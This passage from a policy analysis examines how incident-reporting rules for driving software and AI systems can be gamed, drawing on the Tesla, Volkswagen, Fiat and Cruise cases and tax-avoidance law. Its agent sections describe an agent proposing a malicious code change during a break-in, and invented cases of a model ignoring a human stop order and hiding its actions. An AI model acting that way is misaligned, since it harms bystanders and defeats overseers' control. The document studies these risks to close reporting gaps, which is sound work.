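### How far ahead a system can foresee a crash

A maker can deliberately exploit a time window only if its software can predict a crash before the window opens. The window should therefore be longer than the software can predict ahead. If the software can predict a crash eight seconds ahead and the window is five seconds, it can hand control to the driver six seconds before the crash, and the crash will not count. With a 30-second window, it would have to hand over control 22 seconds before it could predict the crash.

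For 109 crashes in which a Tesla using Autopilot hit something in its path, NHTSA measured how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |

In 90 of the 109 crashes (about 83%), the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds. Software that could see as well as an attentive driver could in principle have switched off before a five-second window began in 59 of the 109 crashes, and before a ten-second window began in 19. NHTSA does not say how many hazards were visible for more than 30 seconds, but at 65 mph that would require a clear view of more than half a mile.

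These figures measure what a human could have seen, which is only a rough guide to what the software could foresee. Autopilot had failed to deal with hazards in plain view, so it probably foresaw them later than a human could. Later systems may get more warning. A live map that reports a stopped lorry two miles ahead gives a car at 65 mph nearly two minutes' notice. A drafter could allow for this by starting the window 30 seconds before the crash or when the system first registered the hazard, whichever is earlier.

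Drivers also need time to take over. When NHTSA defended the 30-second window in May 2026, it cited the time it takes to hand over control and the risk that drivers misunderstand which mode the car is in. Its Tesla data support both reasons. In 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all, so a driver may legally be in control for several seconds before doing anything.

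A long window also changes what a company has to do to avoid reporting. With a 30-second window, the software must return control more than 30 seconds before the crash, which gives most drivers time to look up and brake. If a carmaker redesigned its system to do that, the roads would probably be safer. With a five-second window, a carmaker could avoid the report by returning control six seconds before the crash, which would leave the driver with the same emergency.

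A 30-second window works only if the car keeps a record at least that long. For years, US rules required crash recorders in cars to hold only five seconds of data from before an impact. Many cars with driving software record much more, but a maker that relied on the old minimum could not say what the software was doing in the first 25 seconds of the window. The rule should require a log at least as long as the window, and should treat the system as engaged if the log is missing.

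### What a wide window costs

Carmakers would prefer a shorter window. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the companies selling cars in the United States, asked NHTSA to adopt a five-second window, in line with what it called the EU parameters. Tesla also counts back five seconds in its published safety figures.

The extra 25 seconds bring in more irrelevant crashes when drivers switch the system off more often. If a driver switches it off four times in an hour on a motorway, the longer window adds 100 seconds of manual driving, or about 3% of the hour. With 20 switch-offs an hour in a city, it adds 500 seconds, or about 14%. Some crashes in those seconds will have nothing to do with the software, but others will have happened because the driver was not ready to take over.

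The real data cannot yet separate the two kinds. IIHS (2026), a research body funded by American car insurers, used the reports to study cars with Level 4 systems. It had to exclude 25% of the records because the incident was not on a public road, a human was driving or there had been no crash. Manual driving was only one of those reasons, so it accounted for at most a quarter of the records in that study.

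IIHS proposed that reports should state the level of automation in use immediately before impact. This is a better remedy than a shorter window, because researchers could exclude crashes that happened under manual control, while the agency would still receive reports of those where control changed hands shortly before impact. The form could also ask how many seconds before the crash the automation disengaged, and whether the driver or the software disengaged it. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window when it turns the order into a regulation and has asked for data, and the answers to those two questions would be the most useful data it could get.

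Cutting the window to five seconds would also save less work than it seems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that carmakers have to review every crash they hear about to find out whether it is reportable. It points to an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under an older reporting scheme. But carmakers would still have to check whether the software was on during the five seconds before each crash, so the saving would mostly come from filling in fewer forms.

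NHTSA expects 43 companies to file 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes a year, with each report taking two hours. If they filed a fifth fewer reports, which is a generous guess, they would save about 1,480 hours a year. That is 34 hours per company, or less than one working week.

The wording of the five-second rule could cause problems for anyone who copies it. The rule, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes from a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, covers a system that was "on" during the event or "had been switched to 'on' mode within the last 5 seconds". Read literally, the second condition covers only a system that someone switched on during those five seconds. A system that came on ten minutes before the crash and went off one second before it meets neither condition. A court would probably reject that reading because it makes the five seconds almost useless,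 but "was on at any time in the last 5 seconds" would have ruled it out.

### Twenty minutes in a laboratory

Emissions testing is the best precedent for what companies do with a time window they know in advance. For years, European authorities measured a new car's exhaust in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C, with the car on rollers. The test lasted about 20 minutes and always followed the same pattern of speeds. The car's emissions afterwards did not affect the result. Similarly, Lehman's investors saw its balance sheet only at the end of each quarter.

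Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, the car's wheels turn but the driver hardly touches the steering wheel. The car used its full controls on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs, when the software detected a test, and reduced those controls on the road.

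Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US NOx limit, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. It had broken an explicit ban on such software and hidden the software from the authorities, so this was evasion rather than the use of a gap in the definition.

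A company may need only a timer to game a test of fixed length. In 2016 Germany's motor vehicle authority found that exhaust controls in some Fiat models shut down after about 22 minutes, just over two minutes after the emissions test would have ended. Fiat denied using an illegal device, and the Italian authorities, who had approved the cars, sided with Fiat. The European Commission opened proceedings against Italy in 2017.

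As with Autopilot, timing alone cannot prove intent, but it is stronger evidence against Fiat. There are good reasons for a driving system to disengage when a crash is imminent, but it is hard to see why an engine should need less exhaust cleaning from the 22nd minute onwards.

Other carmakers reduced their cars' emission controls in cool weather, using what became known as temperature windows. EU law bans "defeat devices". The definition covers any part of the design that senses something such as temperature or speed and makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use, even if the car does not recognise a test. But the law exempts devices that a car needs to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate safely, and the carmakers relied on this exemption.

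Even the software that Volkswagen installed to repair its cars after the scandal kept exhaust gas recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33°C. This process lowers NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine. The laboratory test was run within that range, but European temperatures are outside it for much of the year.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that preventing an engine from clogging up or ageing was not enough to justify a defeat device. In July 2022 it ruled on the temperature window, saying that a company may use the exception only against an immediate risk of damage serious enough to create a specific danger while someone is driving. The exception can never cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year. Drafters of incident definitions could adapt that last test by treating an exception as too wide if it would apply to most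 of a company's ordinary operations.

Since September 2017, Europe has also required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust.

| | Old laboratory test | Road test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 20 minutes | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Temperature | 20 to 30°C | −7 to 35°C |
| Route | The same speeds every time | Town, country and motorway, in real traffic |
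| NOx limit for diesel cars | 80 mg per km | 168 mg per km at first, 114 for new models from 2020 |

In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the legal laboratory limit when driven on the road. The first road limit allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit and the next allowed 1.43 times, so both were looser than the laboratory limit but far below what those cars had emitted on the road.

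Carmakers can still tune a car to the conditions the road test covers and let it pollute more outside them, such as at −10°C. They gain much less from this because most driving now falls within those conditions. Making the test longer defeated the 22-minute timer. Software like Volkswagen's became harder to use because the test now resembled ordinary driving.

### When the agent's session ended weeks ago

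Companies have less opportunity to game crash reporting than they had to game exhaust tests, because nobody knows in advance when a crash will happen. That unpredictability offers less protection with software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. An agent works in sessions, and the harm may come hours or weeks after a session ends.

Suppose an agent tidies a company's database and leaves behind a script that runs on the first of each month. Three weeks later, when no AI system is running, the script deletes the records of 40,000 customers. In the real break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's account, one agent proposed a malicious change to the company's private code. If staff had accepted it, the harm could have come long after the agent had stopped.

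The American state laws and the EU AI Act set no time window, so they neither exclude such cases nor clearly include them. A developer could argue that its "loss of control" ended when the session did, and that what followed was an ordinary software fault. A drafter should state in the text whether such cases count.

The principle that works for cars doesn't give a usable length for the time window when applied to agents. How far ahead a car can predict events depends mainly on the range of its sensors. An agent that schedules a script can predict the exact date it will run, and could end its session at any time before then. It could even plan a handover, for example by sending an engineer a note that the work is complete and needs checking. Most sessions end because the task is finished, but a developer that wanted fewer reportable incidents could easily limit every session to an hour.

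A longer fixed window, such as 24 hours or 30 days from the end of a session, is easy to apply but works badly for software that people use all day. If a company's 1,000 engineers each start 20 sessions a day, every outage will follow an agent's session by minutes. A 24-hour window would cover all of them, including one caused by a power cut, and would still miss the script that ran three weeks later.

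Another option is to tie the window to the agent's lasting effects. The agent counts as active for as long as anything it started or changed, such as a script, a password, a setting or an instruction to another agent, is still operating. This rule includes the Friday script and leaves out the power cut. But code can stay in use for decades, and AI now writes much of the new code at some companies. A drafter needs some way to close the window, or a developer may have to trace a fault to a change an agent made ten years earlier.

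A rule can do that by counting a handover only if the person taking over had time to act. It would not count Autopilot's last-second exits in the crashes that NHTSA analysed, or an agent's 2 a.m. warning to an empty office that a faulty backup will overwrite the only good copy at 2:10. The person must also know what the agent did and be able to undo it. The engineer who inherited the Friday script had three weeks to act but did not know about it.

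The table applies each rule to four invented cases.

| Case | 24 hours from end of session | Lasting effects, with no end | Lasting effects until a real handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script deletes records three weeks later; nobody knew of it | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Agent warns an empty office ten minutes before data is lost | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Engineer spends two days checking and rewriting an agent's code, which fails three months later | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
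| Power cut causes an outage an hour after an agent drafted an email | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The combined rule gives the most sensible results and could be worded like this: "An AI system counts as active until everything it started or changed has stopped operating, or a person has taken over. A person has taken over only if they knew what the system had done and had the time, means and authority to prevent the harm."

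The weak point of this draft is the word "knew". A company could have an engineer click "approve" on everything its agents produce and call each click a handover. An engineer who approves 300 changes in an hour has 12 seconds for each one and cannot know what they all do. The rule should therefore say that approval alone does not prove knowledge, and should require the developer to show that the person had examined the change that caused the harm. If companies responded by reviewing their agents' work properly, the rule would be having its intended effect.

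A developer could also keep too few records to tell which changes its agents made. As with a car's missing log, the rule should presume that the system was still active. Storing the records forever would be expensive, so a drafter might end the window after, say, two years. That limit should not apply if the agent made the change without permission or concealed it, because people are least likely to find those changes within two years.

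For cars, the handover rule would be a poor replacement for the 30 seconds. Companies could argue, in thousands of crashes a year, over whether eight seconds was enough for a particular driver on a particular road. One UN regulation on automated lane-keeping gives drivers ten seconds to respond before the car may begin stopping by itself, but a distracted driver might need longer. Kaplow's case for precise rules applies well to crashes, but much less well to the delayed harms that agents cause, which are rarer and differ widely from one another.

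## Deciding which system and which company an incident belongs to

A crash or an outage can happen while an AI system is running and still be unrelated to it. The attribution rule, which links a harm to a system and a company, has to deal with such cases. Companies have plenty of room to dispute attribution, because most harms have several causes and a company can often honestly point to the others.

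### From "materially contribute" to "alleged to contribute"

California's SB 53 uses two tests of causation. Its loss-of-control category doesn't specify whether "causing" death or injury means being the only cause, the main cause or one of several. For catastrophic risk, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a matching exemption for harm a model causes "in combination with other software" without materially contributing to it, which implies that a model can cause harm without being a material cause. A company therefore has to decide whether its model was a cause and then whether it was a material one, with no percentage or example to guide it.

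The EU AI Act covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. Lawyers call this a but-for test. The harm still counts if it results from a human decision that the system influenced. In the Commission's examples, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan, and a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.

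NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires almost no judgment about cause. A car is involved in a crash if it physically hits another road user, whoever was at fault. A car that hits nothing is also involved if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact, for example by braking. The company has to report even if it has not verified the allegation or does not agree with it.

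The table applies each test to an invented case. A robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow, and the van behind, which was following too closely, swerves and kills a cyclist. The robotaxi touches nothing. The tests are ordered from the one that leaves the most to the company's judgment to the one that leaves the least.

| Test | What the company has to judge | Does it report the cyclist's death? |
|---|---|---|
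| "Materially contribute" | Whether the system was a cause, and how important a cause | Probably not, if it blames the van's driver |
| "Causing" | Whether the system was a cause, in an undefined sense | Arguable |
| "Directly or indirectly" | Whether the harm would probably have happened anyway | Yes, because the van would not have swerved |
| "Contributes or is alleged to contribute" | Whether anyone has alleged a contribution | Yes, as soon as someone blames the braking |

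### Blaming the person who clicked "approve"

The Commission's draft treats a human decision as one link in a chain of causes, but it excludes incidents due to users' "unexpected errors" or to wrong and unexpected use. Providers could use this exclusion to avoid reporting.

A bank employee who confirms 240 of a credit-scoring system's refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. In its manual, the provider instructs staff to check every refusal against the applicant's documents, which takes ten minutes. If the system turns out to have been rejecting people from certain neighbourhoods, the provider can say that the staff ignored the manual. It could even write the manual with that defence in mind, since it can add a demanding instruction at no expense to itself.

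This defence ought to fail. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make human overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output, so a provider can hardly call such reliance unexpected. But the provider is the first to judge whether the defence applies, and the draft guidance doesn't mention this point. A drafter can settle it with one sentence: "A person's approval of an AI system's output or action does not break the link between the system and the harm." The rule should also require the provider to show, not just assume, that it could not have anticipated a user's error.

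### Where an event ends: the Cruise crash

A company can also shift blame to a human by choosing where its account of an event stops. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove off. The impact threw the woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a unit of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California explains in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car had not detected anyone underneath and was trying to pull over.

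Up to the first stop, the incident involved a hit-and-run driver and a car that could not brake in time. The software alone caused the dragging, which a safety agency would want to know about more than any other part of the incident.

Cruise filed its first report on 3 October, within the one day that the order then allowed. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the written accounts in that report and in a second one on 11 October covered events only until the car first stopped. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November.

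Cruise knew about the dragging from the start. An outside law firm found that more than 100 employees had known before the company met officials on 3 October, and Cruise later published the findings. Staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but the part that showed the dragging did not play at the meeting with NHTSA. Cruise sent the agency the full video the same day but did not correct its written report. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm also found Cruise had shown the media an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver.

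Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. Federal prosecutors charged it with providing a false record to influence an investigation, and agreed to defer prosecution for three years if it met their terms. California's utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). These penalties total a little over $2.1 million, but California also suspended Cruise's licence, which probably cost it far more.

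Cruise filed a false report by leaving out the dragging; it did not exploit a gap in the definition. Its car had hit a pedestrian, so it had to report the crash whoever was at fault, and NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". If NHTSA had asked only for a description of "the crash", Cruise could have defended the omission by arguing that the crash ended when the car first stopped and that the dragging was a separate event.

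Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details about the software or the incident to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. A drafter should therefore define in the rule when an incident ends, with wording such as "An incident continues until the system has stopped acting and nobody remains in danger from what it did."

### Splitting the work until no part is material

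AI developers can also divide up an event by spreading the work among several systems. METR estimates that only about 5% of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a released model. If a rule covered only released models that had "materially contributed" to an incident, a lawyer could argue that 5% was not material. If five suppliers each provided one model, each could claim that its share was only 20% and blame the other four.

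Courts have dealt with similar arguments in tax cases since the 1930s. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, in 1928, she created a new company, had the shares moved into it and closed it six days later, which passed the shares to her at a lower rate of tax. Every step fitted the words of the law on company reorganisations. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but held that the law did not cover this arrangement, because the new company had done no business and existed only to pass her the shares.

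British judges took a similar position in *Ramsay* (1981). A farming company with a taxable gain of about £188,000 bought a ready-made scheme to produce a loss. It made two loans on equal terms, then doubled the interest on one and cut the interest on the other to zero. The later steps were supposed to leave it with a tax-free gain on one asset and a deductible loss on another. The House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found that the company had made neither a real gain nor a real loss.

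The steps in *Furniss v. Dawson* (1984) did not cancel out in this way. A family selling its clothing companies tried to postpone the tax by first exchanging its shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which then sold the clothing companies to the buyer. The new company was real and kept the money. The House of Lords still ruled that the family owed tax as if it had sold directly, because the parties had planned the steps together and using the new company had no commercial purpose except to avoid tax.

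American courts use three tests to decide whether to combine steps:

- Binding commitment: was someone legally bound to take the later steps when the first one happened?
- End result: did the parties intend from the outset to reach one result through all the steps?
- Interdependence: would the earlier steps have been pointless without the later ones?

The interdependence test suits AI agents best because it depends on how the work fitted together, which can be checked in logs. Companies can escape a binding-commitment test by not signing a contract. An intention test fails when an agent picks another company's tool halfway through a task, because nobody planned that combination.

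However, courts will not always combine steps for a drafter. In *Barclays Mercantile v. Mawson* (2004), a finance company bought a gas pipeline between Scotland and Ireland for about £91 million and leased it straight back to the seller. Most of the money then returned to the Barclays group through a series of deposits. The tax authority called the purchase effectively a sham, or something close to it. The House of Lords still allowed the tax deduction, because the law required only that the finance company had spent money on equipment for its trade, which it had, regardless of what the seller did with the money.

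A court would probably reach the same answer under an incident rule about harm "caused by the developer's model", because that wording refers to one model and not to the whole chain. Legislatures have added anti-avoidance rules to tax law, but the drafter of an incident rule can avoid much of the problem by defining the system broadly from the start.

### Giving the duty to a company without the logs

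The EU AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must report and investigate serious incidents. A deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

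A deployer that can't reach the provider takes on the provider's obligations, and the draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. A hospital or a small employer could then have to investigate a system whose inner workings it has never seen. The Act requires deployers to keep the system's logs only if they control them, and a provider that runs its software on its own servers usually keeps that control. So a provider that is slow to answer could leave the reporting to the deployer, which is less able to do it. The final guidance should state that the provider's obligations continue after the deployer takes them on, and that the provider must give the deployer the logs.

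In California, a company that builds a product on someone else's frontier model has no duty to report, even if it learns of the harm first. It can report voluntarily, because the state's reporting form is also open to the public, but it may not want to embarrass its supplier.

NHTSA handles this better by making each company on its list independently responsible for reporting a crash or ensuring that another company has reported it. This stops companies from each assuming that the other will file. One report is enough unless a second company has materially different information. The first company to report can therefore choose how to describe the crash, and the second may decide that its information isn't different enough to require another report.

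### Three companies and a cashew sauce

These problems can combine. Suppose a supplier adds cashews to a sauce and emails the new recipe to a chain of canteens.

1. Company A's model summarises the email but leaves out the last line, which lists the cashews.
2. Company B's agent finds the allergen field empty and copies last year's entry into it.
3. Company C's agent labels the dish "nut free", because the entry lists no nuts.
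4. A canteen manager approves 200 menu changes with one click.

Four customers end up in hospital. Removing any one of the steps would have prevented this, so under a but-for test each company's system was a cause. Under a material contribution test, each company can blame the manager, and each also has a plausible excuse of its own. Company A supplied only a summary, Company B's entry had been right for a year, and Company C applied a sensible rule to bad data.

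The earlier test for drafts, which looks at labels, events and knowledge, shows how little these excuses cost.

| Company | Change the label | Change the event | Avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Call the model a "text tool"; almost free | Let an affiliate run it under a separate contract; cheap | Delete customers' documents at once; cheap, and good for privacy |
| B | Call the copied entry a "suggestion"; almost free | Split the agent into two services; some engineering work | Do not log where entries come from; almost free |
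| C | Call the manager the decision-maker; almost free | Add a second approval click; almost free | Do not ask canteens about complaints; almost free |

A clause for this case could read: "AI systems that use one another's outputs to complete a task count as one system. If the harm would probably not have happened without that system, every company that supplied or ran part of it must ensure that one of them reports, and must share the records needed to do so. A person's approval does not change this."

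The first sentence restates the interdependence test in plainer words. Under it, a "text tool" whose output goes into a menu is part of the system, whatever its label. The test also covers Company A's affiliate, Company B's two services, and a chain that the agents put together themselves. It excludes the firm that hosts the canteens' email, because that firm supplies no AI system. The authority receives one report about the whole chain instead of none.

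It is harder to prevent companies from avoiding knowledge. Company A may never hear about the customers, so the rules need to require the canteens to tell all three companies. Deleted documents are also difficult to deal with, because some customers want them deleted. A compromise would be to require a record of which model produced which output, without the full text, and to presume that a company's system contributed if that record is missing.

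The developer of a popular model could become part of thousands of chains under this clause. Following up on each customer's report would be a heavy burden, so the rule could let the developer meet its duty by supplying its records and getting written confirmation that another company has reported.

### Choosing the category with lighter duties

A company can also keep an incident out of the reports by putting its system into a category with lighter duties. For driving software, that category is Level 2, and whether a system counts as Level 2 depends partly on what it can do and partly on what its maker tells drivers to do.

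NHTSA notes that companies have misclassified automated driving systems as Level 2 systems, and vice versa. This suggests confusion more than gaming, since a company seeking lighter reporting duties would have no reason to call a Level 2 system automated. The errors also make comparisons between the two groups less reliable when they use older figures.

If California classed Tesla's cars as autonomous, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Tesla has long told the state that its "Full Self-Driving" software is Level 2. According to The Deep Dive, a Tesla lawyer wrote in a December 2020 letter that the company did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task.

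Tesla's reports to the state are consistent with that position. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock As Tesla Fails To Apply* (2026) reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, the sixth year in a row, and only 562 since 2016. Waymo logged more than 13 million miles between 2014 and 2023. Tesla's "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses human drivers who supervise the software.

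Several scholars think Tesla chose the wrong category. Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argue that Tesla avoids supervision by choosing its own classification, and that states should treat the software as Level 3 or 4 because of what it can do. Smith (2021), a law professor, argues that California's rules must cover unfinished automated systems that still need a human driver for safety, because otherwise the state's category of autonomous testing "with a driver" would be empty. Smith acknowledges a "linguistic loophole" in the legislation but thinks a careful reading can close it.

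A zero in the state's records doesn't show who is right, because an honest maker of a Level 2 system would also report zero. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) is also inconclusive. The department found that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading marketing, which fits Tesla's claim that the software is only driver assistance. Elon Musk's repeated statements that a driverless service in California was months away fit the critics' view better. Internal plans that contradicted what Tesla told the state would be much stronger evidence of gaming.

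NHTSA partly deals with this by counting a prototype as an automated driving system if the maker intends it to become one, even with a safety driver on board. But the maker knows its intentions better than anyone else. Attaching the same duties to the same harm in both categories would be safer, because the label would no longer affect what the company has to do.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, instead asked NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting altogether, arguing that the agency already receives injury claims and owners' complaints. The reporting burden is growing, since about half of new cars in the 2025 model year were available with hands-on Level 2 steering. But Level 2 crashes account for about two-fifths of the first reports that NHTSA expects, and owners who complain about a crash don't always mention that the software was on. Ending these reports would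 also give a company that wants to hide crashes a much stronger reason to label its system Level 2.

### Reports of harm that AI did not cause

A broad attribution rule will include some harms that the AI system had nothing to do with. Marsh (2026), who runs a small company called Robo Shepherd, objects in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* that NHTSA's definition of a crash includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. The Alliance adds that raw crash counts are a poor basis for comparing companies because they don't account for how many cars each company has on the road or how far those cars drive.

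NHTSA accepts much of the second point. It also warns that a carmaker whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them. Readers who blame the software for every reported crash will therefore be unfair to the companies that keep the best records, and may give others a reason to collect less data.

The remedy is to collect better information with each report. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its vehicles' mileage by zip code, so at least some companies can supply such figures. The form could also include a field for the company's view of the cause, and the authority could list separately the crashes in which another driver hit a stationary car. These changes would help readers discount irrelevant reports without letting the company decide which ones the authority sees.

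The Cruise crash is a good reason not to filter earlier. It began when a human driver hit a pedestrian, which Cruise could not influence. A rule that excluded crashes started by someone else would have given the company an argument for not reporting it at all.

NHTSA's wording needs changes before it would work for general-purpose AI. If a hospital uses AI to take notes on all its patients, a rule that only requires the system to be in use would cover every death there. The rule should instead require that an output or action of the system contributed to the harm. Allegations are also much easier to make against a chatbot than against a car that has been in a crash, so an allegation should count only if it identifies a particular output or action and a particular harm. A grieving family could still do that with a saved conversation.

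## Starting the reporting clock

A family's complaint about a chatbot can also start the reporting clock, but only if the rule allows an allegation to start it. Most AI rules count the days from something that happens inside the company, such as a discovery or a decision, which gives the company a good deal of control over when the report is due.

### What each clock runs from

| Rule | The clock starts when the company | First report | Updates |
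|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional |
| New York, from January 2027 | determines that there was an incident, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours as California | Optional |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | finds that a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely, with an outer limit that runs from awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A complete report must follow an incomplete one |
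| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| NHTSA, Standing General Order | receives notice, including an unverified allegation | 5 calendar days; the 15th of the next month for less serious automated-driving crashes | By the 15th of the next month if certain facts change |

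The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack doesn't define "discovering" a critical safety incident. Suppose engineers learn on a Monday that a model has hidden its actions from them, and the safety team takes five weeks to conclude that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the developer discovered the incident on the Monday and spent five weeks classifying it. The developer could reply that it saw only odd behaviour on the Monday and discovered the incident five weeks later, because the increased risk is part of the definition. The text doesn't settle the question, but the state has the better argument, since on the developer's reading the 15-day reporting period could start whenever the developer liked.

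The 24-hour duty to warn the police or another suitable authority is weaker still, because it applies only once the developer has recognised both that a critical safety incident has happened and that it puts someone in imminent danger.

New York's governor at first described a similar clock. The signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said the 72 hours started only when the company determined that an incident had occurred. The final text, published as the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), also starts the clock when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief".

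The legislature joined the two starting points with "or" and didn't say which one governs. A developer that learned the facts in March and made its determination in May could report within 72 hours of the determination and claim to have met one of the deadlines. A court would probably reject this reading because it would make the words about facts pointless, but the legislature could have ruled it out by adding "whichever is earlier". Illinois avoided the problem by counting only from when the developer learns the facts.

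Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, if someone has died, a suspected link to the AI system is enough to start the duty to report immediately. The final deadline runs from awareness of the serious incident, so a slow investigation shouldn't extend it. However, the Act defines a "serious incident" as one that an AI system led to, so a provider could say that it wasn't aware of one until it had found the link. The deadline would be harder to delay if it ran from awareness of the harm.

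Setting different deadlines for different harms also gives a company a reason to pick the slower category. Under the code of practice, as summarised by act legal, an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers and wipes them could have caused a cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline, or serious harm to property, which has a 15-day deadline. The rule should require the company to meet the shortest deadline that applies. The code does stop providers from delaying reports by grouping similar incidents, because a grouped report must meet the deadline for the earliest one.

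The Standing General Order gives companies the least control over when the clock starts. NHTSA defines "notice" as information from any internal or external source, in any form, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company has notice of a crash once it has facts, or alleged facts, that would meet the definition of a crash, even if it hasn't verified them.

NHTSA wanted reports soon after a crash, while the evidence was fresh, so it rejected a proposal to verify incidents before reporting them. It also refused the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's request to set the deadline in business days. A carmaker that hears about a serious crash on Wednesday 23 December 2026 must report it by Monday 28 December. If only business days counted, it would have until the 31st.

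### One injury, three clocks

In an invented case, an AI developer uses its own frontier model to manage the power supply of a data centre in March 2027.

- On Monday 1 March, the model keeps the power on after a contractor's electrician orders it to stop, and the electrician suffers serious burns.
- On Wednesday 3 March, the contractor emails the developer, alleging that the model ignored the order.
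- On Monday 8 March, an engineer finds the ignored order in the logs.
- On Thursday 25 March, the developer's incident committee, which meets once a month, decides that the company had lost control of the model and that this caused the burns.

NHTSA's order doesn't apply to data centres, so the table borrows only its clock.

| Clock | Starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an allegation, 5 days (NHTSA) | 3 March | 8 March |
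| Facts that support a reasonable belief, 72 hours (New York) | 8 March | 11 March |
| "Discovering", 15 days (California), if the engineer's find counts | 8 March | 23 March |
| "Discovering", 15 days (California), if only the committee's decision counts | 25 March | 9 April |

New York could argue that the contractor's email already supported a reasonable belief, which would bring its deadline forward to 6 March. The two readings of California's word "discovering" start the clock 17 days apart, which is longer than the time California allows for reporting.

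If New York had kept the clock in the governor's memo, the report would have been due on 28 March. So a 72-hour deadline that starts from a decision can expire later than a 15-day deadline that starts from a fact. The starting point matters more here than the number of days, which is what legislators who want faster reports tend to argue about.

### Postponing the decision

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The clock starts when the company itself determines that the incident is material, meaning broadly that a reasonable investor would think it important. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

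The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay when it adopted the rule. A company may not put off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or rewrite its procedures during an incident to give itself more time to decide. If it still lacks some of the required details when the disclosure is due, it must say so and amend the filing later.

This guard would catch a developer that cancelled a meeting to avoid a finding. It would work less well against the committee in the data centre case, because a committee that has always met once a month hasn't postponed anything. Someone also has to discover the delay and show that it was unreasonable, which is harder when the incident never becomes public. A drafter who wants the company to make a judgment before reporting should therefore set a fixed deadline for that judgment. For example, the rule could require a company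 that hasn't decided within seven days to report the incident as if it had found it reportable.

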